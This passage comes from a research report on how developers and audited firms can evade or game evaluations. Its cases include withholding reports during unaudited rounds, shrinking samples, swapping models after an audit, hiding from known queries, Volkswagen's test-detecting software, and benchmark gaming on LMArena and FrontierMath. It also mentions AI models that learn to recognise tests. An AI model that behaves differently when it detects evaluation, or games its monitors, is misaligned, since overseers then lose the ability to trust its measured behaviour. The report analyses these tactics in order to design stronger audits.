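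The table gives the average number of rounds before the first flag, over 30 runs with different random numbers. A run without a flag counts as 12 rounds.

| Tactic | One-shot | Periodic | Announced random | Sample-size floor | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Attrition | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
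| Off-audit drift | never | never | never | never | never |

The attrition results come from runs where the true rate starts at 30%, low enough for the auditee to use the tactic in every round. The true rate starts at 50% in the other runs.

### Unaudited rounds and thin evidence

Every policy eventually catches an auditee that exaggerates by the same amount each time. The two tactics that most often escape detection do so for different reasons.

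Off-audit drift works because the auditor leaves some rounds unchecked and the auditee knows which. Attrition works even in the rounds that the auditor checks, because the small sample widens the margin. Burnat and Davidson prove that the auditee can always use at least one of these strategies against an auditor who fixes the audit dates in advance and relies only on the formula above. The auditee can misreport in any round the auditor skips, and if the auditor checks every round, it can shrink its sample.

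The proof covers misreports too large to pass with a full sample but small enough to pass with a reduced one. In the example above, these are misreports of between 3.1 and 9.8 points. An auditee that exaggerates by only 2 points doesn't need either trick, since the auditor can't distinguish 2 points from chance even with 1,000 cases.

More frequent audits therefore leave the auditee fewer rounds in which to hide a misreport, but they don't make it provide more evidence in each round.

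### A sample-size floor, escalation and a private schedule

The sample-size floor is the only policy that ever flags attrition, and it does so at the first audit, in the third round. An auditee could respond by reporting exactly 500 cases. The margin at that size is about 4.4 points, so the auditor would still flag a 5-point exaggeration but would miss a 4-point one.

The floor also flags honest companies that have few cases to report. A developer might have only 200 recorded attempts to misuse its model for a rare kind of attack. Burnat and Davidson found no good compromise within their set-up, because the rule is based only on the number of cases, which doesn't distinguish a small population from a deliberately reduced one. They suggest looking at how the number changes over time. A company whose sample falls from 1,000 to 100 just as its results worsen deserves more suspicion than one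 that has always had 100 cases.

Escalation has a more mixed record. To compare policies, Burnat and Davidson add up the misreporting in unaudited rounds, so a 5-point misreport about 1,000 cases adds 50 to the total. Against steady drift, the total is 400 with the periodic auditor and 200 with the escalating auditor. But much of this apparent improvement comes from doing more audits, because the escalating auditor audits eight rounds instead of four and the total leaves out misreports in audited rounds, whether or not anyone corrects them.

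Against attrition, the escalating auditor notices the 5-point gap at its first audit and begins checking every round. It still never flags the auditee, because each gap falls within the wide margin for 100 cases. Escalation fails more completely against off-audit drift. The auditee reports honestly in the fifth and ninth rounds, so the auditor sees nothing suspicious and never starts the extra audits. The total of 500 is worse than under the periodic schedule.

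Keeping the audit dates private works much better against off-audit drift than publishing them. When the random schedule is public, the auditee escapes in all 30 runs. When the auditor draws the dates in the same way but keeps them secret, the auditee needs another strategy. Burnat and Davidson try two simple ones, and the auditor catches both in every run. An auditee that exaggerates in every round receives its first flag after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guesses four audit dates and reports honestly only in those rounds lasts 2.1 rounds.

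This result depends partly on how often the simulated auditees exaggerate. The one that guesses the dates still exaggerates in eight rounds out of 12, so it would escape four random audits only if it guessed all four dates correctly, a chance of 1 in 495. An auditee that exaggerated just once would escape two times in three. A private schedule therefore limits how often a company can misreport without much risk of being caught, but leaves it a fair chance of hiding a single bad result. It also requires an auditor who can begin without warning, because a developer that has to prepare access for each audit will know the date.

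Repeated audits can also flag honest companies. In a separate test, the simulated auditee was honest and made only ordinary sampling errors, but under the policies with four audits it still received at least one flag in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs. A standard statistical correction, which widens the margin to allow for the number of audits, reduced this to 6.5% or less. It also slowed the detection of cherry-picking under the periodic policy, from an average of 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

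### How much the benchmark says about real companies

Burnat and Davidson chose numbers that make each tactic work: a 5-point exaggeration, which lies between the two margins, and a tenfold cut in the sample, which widens the margin enough to hide the exaggeration. Attrition would fail if the auditee could only halve its sample. The benchmark shows how a particular audit rule can fail, but it does not estimate how often companies use any of these tactics, and it has no data from individual companies. The one study of real reports that it draws on for context, an audit of the Digital Services Act's database of moderation decisions, found inconsistencies between platforms but did not establish that any were deliberate.

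The benchmark also gives auditees no reward for misreporting and no penalty for being caught, so its results can't show which tactic a profit-seeking developer would choose, or whether it would cheat at all. A real company might stop after the auditor first flags a problem, or might report honestly from the beginning for fear of a scandal.

The simulation gives the auditor an unrealistic advantage by revealing the exact truth in every audited round. Outside evaluators of frontier models usually have only their own imperfect measurements, which would make small misreports harder to detect. The simulation also reduces the audit to one number, but a real developer may change the model between audits or argue about what the number should measure.

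### Moving effort away from the harms an audit sees least well

A developer can report every figure honestly and still leave people worse off by concentrating on fixing the problems the auditor sees clearly and neglecting the rest. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study this behavior in audits that use differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person in the data.

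In this model, an auditor wants to measure several harms, such as the rates at which a screening system wrongly rejects people from different groups. It has a fixed privacy budget to divide among these statistics. Giving one statistic more of the budget makes it more precise but leaves the others noisier. The auditor also has limited staff to follow up on its findings. It announces how it will divide the budget and the staff, and the developer then decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm.

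The developer in the model cares about the harm that shows up in the audit and about the cost of repairs, but not about the harm itself. Each harm has a visibility score, s, which is the share of follow-up staff assigned to it multiplied by a measure of how informative its statistic is. In one worked example, there are three harms of size 1, and effort m reduces a harm to e^(−m) at a cost of m²/2. The developer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as the visible harm it removes:

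m = s × e^(−m)

If the auditor treats all three harms equally, each has a score of about 0.21. The developer spends 0.18 on each, leaving each at 0.84 of its original level.

Now suppose society considers the first harm three times as important as each of the others, and the auditor gives it most of the staff and privacy budget. The first harm's score rises to about 0.55, while the others' scores fall to 0.05. The developer more than doubles its effort on the first harm and almost stops working on the other two. The first harm falls to 0.69, and the others rise to 0.95 each. Weighted by importance, the remaining harm falls from 4.19 to 3.97, but the unweighted total rises from about 2.51 to 2.59.

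So the auditor's trade is reasonable only if its weights are right. Burnat and Davidson warn that an auditor with commercial ties to the developer could choose weights that make the developer look good, and they suggest independent scrutiny of the weights.

They also prove that the developer's response makes matters worse when two harms are equal in size and equally hard to reduce, the developer uses its whole repair budget, and the less visible harm matters at least as much as the other. Each additional unit of effort on a harm achieves less, so concentrating on the more visible harm removes less harm overall than dividing the budget equally. Outside those conditions, the response can help or hurt. As in the example, an auditor can take advantage of it by making the most important harm the easiest to see.

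Auditing hardest where harm is greatest isn't always best either. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two harms are equally large, but one statistic needs much less of the privacy budget to become precise. Dividing the budget equally, as this rule would, wastes some of it on the statistic that is already fairly precise.

Burnat and Davidson propose a method for choosing the division while anticipating the developer's response, and report a preliminary test on simulated data. They measure the remaining harm, giving more weight to harms that are important and poorly observed. At the tightest privacy budget, all the methods performed about the same. At the other budgets, theirs reduced this measure by 5–14% compared with an equal division when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more than others. Giving more attention to more important harms achieves part of that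 reduction, and the new method beat that simpler approach by 13–20%.

These percentages are weak evidence about real audits. The simulated developer finds its best response almost perfectly, and the auditor must know the developer's repair costs and budget. Burnat and Davidson leave open whether real developers respond to announced audit plans as the simulated one does. They also describe privacy-protected audits of AI harms as a prospect, not as something regulators already do. Their more general point, that a developer will neglect what an auditor sees poorly, depends only on the developer wanting to look good and having limited resources. It would apply equally if an evaluator tested thoroughly for hacking but only briefly for deception.

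### Changing the model or its answers

In the simulations above, the auditor can at least establish the truth about whatever it checks. A developer that controls the model may be able to undermine even this by changing the model after the audit. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) asked how much an auditor can guarantee if the developer might do this.

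An auditor wants to know whether a model with yes-or-no outputs, such as a loan approval system, outputs yes equally often for two groups of people. The auditor has only black-box access and knows what type of model the company uses, but not the exact model. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to all the auditor's queries. If any of those answers changed, the auditor could detect the switch by repeating the queries.

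If the type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the auditor can't infer anything from the audited answers about how the new model will treat everyone else. Choosing queries cleverly then works no better than choosing them at random, and the guarantee is very weak. The difference between the two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the differences still possible after a switch span a range of 1.8. To narrow that range to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

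Real models can't produce every possible pattern, but Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can match any answers on a limited set of queries and still be accurate, in a particular sense, on the rest. They also tested four common types of model on data about students, defendants and incomes. On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best predictions usually produced models that were easy to audit. A company could choose more flexible settings to make the audit harder, and in most cases this reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

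A random sample still gives a good estimate of the model that the company shows the auditor, so the result doesn't make audits useless. The only difficulty is knowing that customers will get the same model. The experiments used small models and a single measure of fairness, so they don't directly measure how easily a developer could game an audit of a large language model. But language models are very flexible, and flexibility is what weakens the guarantee.

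Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require companies to supply certificates that an auditor can check. Chou, Huynh and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) that a company can choose whichever of several equally accurate models suits its interests, and that even an auditor with the code and training data may not detect this unless the company registered its selection plan in advance.

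Later work has looked for ways to make black-box audits harder to cheat. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that gives the auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. The auditor collects its own examples with known correct answers and uses them to check whether the company's answers are plausible as well as fair. This can expose a company that has altered too many answers, but only if the company doesn't know how the auditor judges plausibility. A company that does know can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public test set is a poor defence against this kind of cheating.

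The auditor may also need to hide its queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements the regulators would find. This made the service look cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

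A company that knows the queries may be able to hide unfairness by changing very few answers. If an auditor sends 400 queries, half about each group, the company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the company and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of queries, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones it has read. The selection includes answers to a few queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer.

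In tests on three datasets, with an agreed set twice the size of the hidden selection, a company had to change about four times as many answers to conceal half of its unfairness. The proportion of changed answers therefore doubled, and the auditor's chance of noticing one often nearly doubled too. With 50 known answers, the chance of catching a company that hid a gender difference in credit decisions rose from 20% to 36%. For a racial difference in predictions about reoffending, it rose from 68% to 90%. But where one group made up only 8% of the data, the chance stayed low, rising from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the company needed to change so few answers.

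The company can still alter answers throughout the agreed set and behave differently on anything outside it. The protocol also assumes that the auditor can write down its queries beforehand. This assumption fits a loan-approval system better than a test of an AI agent, where each new prompt may depend on what the agent has just done.

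## Experiments and fraud cases in other audited industries

The simulated auditors in the previous section always reported what they found. Real auditors often depend for their income on the company they are checking, and researchers have measured how this affects audit reports in other industries. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

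In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

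*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all lacked confidence in. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, and most of the plants made textiles. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings instead of taking them.

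The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
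- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants that were still under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

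Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gases, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% there. Plants controlling their pollution to just meet the limit at the lowest cost would not explain this difference, because the re-checks would have found them in the band too. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 84.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% in the re-checks.

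The new system cut this gap by about 80%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the limit for soot and dust, while the re-checks found 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. One common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is useful but would leave the average plant far above the limit. The trial found no clear increase in the share of readings that met the legal limits.

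The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered the utility to cut its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore faced little risk of these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

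The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the fall in air pollution alone could have been due to chance. Several extremely dirty plants under the old system also raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

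### Which of the four changes worked

The trial tested the changes together, so it can't isolate each one's effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor known for leniency would keep winning business despite occasional re-checks if plants could still choose their auditors. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect a guaranteed fee and invent the readings.

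Some of the data helps narrow down the explanation. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, over the whole trial, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if it came from a plant under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain that difference, and neither can the extra income alone, since a firm had that money whichever plant it was visiting.

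There is also some evidence that the bonuses worked. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, something else that changed then could have caused the jump. The evidence for re-checks is even weaker. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at old-system plants, perhaps because they had learned that re-checks could happen there too.

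The Gujarat trial did not separately estimate the effects of random assignment or central payment, the changes that *Outsider Oversight* favours for AI audits. Citing the trial in support of only those two changes therefore goes beyond what it tested.

Gujarat's regulator has since begun assigning auditors at random across the state. In 2015 it introduced software that picks the auditor, so that officials can't influence the choice either. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of August 2025 also use random selection. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian audits also need pooled fees and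 repeat audits by regulators, which would bring them closer to the package the economists tested.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising cars

The Gujarat auditors misreported what the plants emitted. Volkswagen deceived regulators by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it, which would have deceived even an honest auditor.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in Volkswagen cars turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected a test, and made them less effective in normal driving. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

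Exposing the software required measuring the same cars under conditions it would treat as ordinary driving. Repeating the official test would not have worked, because the software would have detected the test every time.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hired a team at West Virginia University to do this. The team (Besch, Thiruvengadam, Kappanna and colleagues, 2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on a variety of routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that they also tested two of the three cars in the California regulator's laboratory. A high reading on the road might have come from a steep hill or a faulty car, and testing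 the same car in the laboratory could rule out a fault that would show up in both places.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one of the two Volkswagens exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard on the road by 15 to 35 times, and the other by 5 to 20 times. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project received only about $69,000, little more than a third of what they had first proposed. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

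Few outsiders had been checking diesel cars' emissions on the road. In October 2014, about five years after the first of these cars went on sale, ICCT (2014) published what it called the most comprehensive report so far on the on-road emissions of the latest diesel cars. It covered only 15 cars and a little over 140 hours of driving.

The university team showed that emissions were too high, but regulators had to find out why. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the EPA and its Californian counterpart demanded an explanation. In September 2015, sixteen months after the team's report, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA then announced that it would screen for such software in future checks.

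### Credit ratings and factory inspections

Neither case isolates the effect of who pays the evaluator. Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison, because one agency changed who paid it while a rival did not.

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) explains that Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so its ratings of the same bonds could serve as a benchmark for S&P's.

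While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. In the published study, Jiang and colleagues found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or those with lower credit quality.

This pattern fits an agency that favours valuable clients, but higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired, and that information might justify a better rating, especially for a risky bond that outsiders find hard to judge. The comparison shows that ratings changed with the source of payment, but we would need data on later defaults to tell whether they became less accurate.

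Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies of credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. They found that the team that monitored ratings judged the debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated it, and that the size of the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

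Making investors pay for credit ratings would not remove every conflict of interest, since an investor who already owns a bond may prefer a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client's position influenced participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the ratings. An AI evaluator paid by a developer's customers, insurers or rivals would also have clients who prefer a particular result.

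Inspections of factories that supply large brands show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of whether nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide followed codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

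Nobody assigned these auditors or payment arrangements at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better factories, and a factory might have fixed its problems since the team's last visit. The training result is harder to explain this way, unless brands tend to send their least trained teams to their best suppliers. It suggests that auditors may miss a lot even when they have no wish to please anyone.

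Audits are meant to improve conditions as well as find violations. In a separate analysis of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more where auditors were highly trained and the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially where both were true. Suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure. These findings lend some support to letting AI evaluators work closely with a developer's staff, provided the developer still has reason to fear that serious problems will become public.

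### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The lesson that transfers best is that evaluators respond to incentives. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under different systems, so an evaluator's good character is not enough to ensure honest reports. Reputation may be a stronger safeguard in AI than it was there, because a few well-known evaluators have a lot to lose from a misleading report. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but they cite recent American history as evidence that even very concentrated markets need oversight.

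Re-checks are much harder to transfer to AI evaluation. The engineers in Gujarat could visit the same plant a few days later, measure the same pollutants with the same technology, and compare the results with a legal limit. A second evaluator could re-check parts of an AI evaluation in a similar way, for example by repeating a fixed set of hacking tasks on a stored copy of the model. This would expose an evaluator who had invented the scores or done the work badly, but it wouldn't show whether the tasks were a good measure of the danger. Nobody can directly measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it would deceive its users in a situation no one has tested.

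Paying AI evaluators for agreement with a re-check could discourage good work. If an evaluator spent three weeks finding an obscure way around a model's safeguards and the second evaluator missed it, the Gujarat formula would count the difference as inaccuracy. Honest evaluators can also disagree about how to score the same behaviour, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Re-checks would be more useful for confirming specific findings, such as whether a reported attack works, than for deciding which evaluator was right about the overall risk.

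Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified evaluators. The Gujarat trial could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to take the same standard measurements. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised. If only two organisations can test properly for deception, random assignment gives each an even chance of examining a given developer next time, so each still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so excluding people with conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. They recommend public registers of such interests, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on auditors selling those companies other services.

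Frequent rotation can also leave auditors too little time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of work, as it surely would with a frontier AI developer. On the other hand, factory auditors recorded fewer violations at places they had visited before. A single long, non-renewable term might be a reasonable compromise, since the evaluator would have time to learn how the company works but could not earn another contract by being lenient. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

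AI developers can also often refuse an evaluation at much lower risk than the Gujarat plants could. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet about three in ten still didn't submit one in a typical year of the trial. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that faced severe penalties, so better AI evaluations may change developers' behaviour very little if a bad result has no serious consequences.

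The Volkswagen case supports testing AI systems in conditions as close as possible to ordinary use, without telling the developer which users are evaluators. But cars are easier to examine independently than AI models, because the manufacturer can't watch every journey or replace the engine overnight once a car has been sold. An outsider who pays to use an AI model normally sends every query to the developer's computers, and the developer can change the model at any time. Outsiders can't buy access to a model that the developer uses only internally.

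Cars also produce nitrogen oxides whenever the engine is running, so a few days of driving can reveal a large excess. But an AI model might behave well in thousands of ordinary conversations and do something dangerous only in rare circumstances. The cause may also be harder to establish, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it. Volkswagen could explain the second set of engine settings because its engineers had written them.

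## How developers' preparations change AI test results

An AI developer wants high scores on some tests and low scores on others, whereas Volkswagen always wanted low readings. On a product benchmark, which compares models on tasks such as mathematics or conversation, a high score attracts customers and investors. On a test of dangerous capability, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or postpone the release. A developer therefore has a reason to prepare thoroughly for the benchmark and put little effort into elicitation on the dangerous-capability test.

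Developers' preparations can change test results without anyone intending it. A developer employs many people to make its models better at mathematics and coding, and they discover the best prompts and tools as they work. It has much less reason to employ people to make a model better at designing weapons, so whoever tests for that ability may have no proven prompts or tools to start with.

Developers can also have an incentive to report high scores on tests of a dangerous ability when customers want that ability. OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

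The best-documented cases concern product benchmarks, whose scores are public and easy to compare.

### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can take one test several times and publish only the best result. The advantage is the same as from shopping among evaluators, but it comes from luck in the test instead of disagreement between evaluators.

Suppose results vary around a model's true score in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two independent results then differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. Three results have three such gaps, one for each pair, and the largest gap equals the other two combined, so it is half the sum of all three. The average distance from the lowest result to the highest is therefore 3 × 1.13σ / 2, or about 1.69σ. Because the curve is symmetrical, the highest result is on average half that distance above the true score, or about 0.85σ.

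If σ is 10 points, a developer that publishes the best of three results gains 8.5 points on average. The best of 10 gains about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20. The lowest of the same number of results is too low by the same amount on average, so a developer that wanted to look safe could publish the lowest.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose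 own models compete on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test unreleased models on LMArena under false names, and that the site did not publish the scores of models that were never released. A sample of contests between January and March 2025 included 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

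So Meta could have chosen the best of 27 scores. Singh and colleagues could not see those scores and don't know how Meta used them. They also point out that a developer usually finishes training with several candidate versions, each better at different tasks, and has to choose one.

To measure how much a developer could gain by submitting several versions of a model, the researchers submitted some of Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation, but its two results are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and about 50 from testing 20.

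LMArena rejected the higher figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new visitors vote. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

The arithmetic above may explain why the estimates are so far apart. Each identical copy had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, σ is about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points by luck. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require a σ of about 65, which is plausible only if voters really like some variants much more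 than others.

New votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, as LMArena says, but not the part that comes from choosing a version voters prefer. LMArena considers that choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the version that wins the most votes on one website isn't necessarily the best for other purposes.

The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy, while LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024. That April, Willison (2024), an independent AI researcher, quoted the rule allowing anonymous tests of unreleased models, which supports LMArena's account. But the leaderboard did not show how many versions a company had tried before the one listed.

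### Training on questions like those in the test

Developers whose models often appear on the site also collect many of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of them and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones. In a sample of prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

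To see how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of examples, then compared each copy's answers with those of a Meta model on 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without data from the site won 23.5% of the comparisons. With 30% of its training examples from the site, it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the extra wins did not come with general improvement.

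LMArena objects that another AI model judged these comparisons, using a fixed set of prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but a less convincing reason to doubt the more general finding that training on questions like those in a test can raise the test score without improving anything else. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the data this way because a high rank is so valuable, but their experiment can't show whether any particular company has.

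### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and announced that it had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard, placing it second. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had optimised the version it submitted for conversation, and that this was not the version the public could download.

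LMArena complained that Meta should have made the difference clearer and had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge found that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on benchmark test questions, and attributed users' uneven results to early technical problems.

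LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and, as Willison (2025) records, promised to add the released version to the site. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version ranked 32nd. The fall from second place probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. Maverick was also a reasonably good model by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models the research organisation was tracking at the time.

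Meta clearly prepared a version that would appeal to voters, and this worked. It is harder to say whether Meta meant to deceive anyone. In Meta's favour, its announcement, which Willison quotes, mentioned an "experimental chat version" beside the score. But the words were easy to overlook, and Willison told The Verge that he had missed them.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave the most direct evidence of intent. In a Financial Times interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was senior enough to have heard this from the people involved, but he was leaving after disagreements with the company and has said he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama.

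The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires developers that want a public score shortly before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the model they submit is identical to the one they will release. Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

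These rules would catch a repeat of the Maverick case, and the new votes should correct for luck. But developers can still test several variants in private and withdraw one before the test is finished. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing every result permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three.

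### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Developers may also pay for the tests their models later take. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems that Epoch created and kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers.

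According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It also has the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch planned to use those 50 for independent tests, but was still finalising them when it published this explanation, after OpenAI had announced o3. Nobody could therefore have used the finished set to check o3's score at the time of the announcement.

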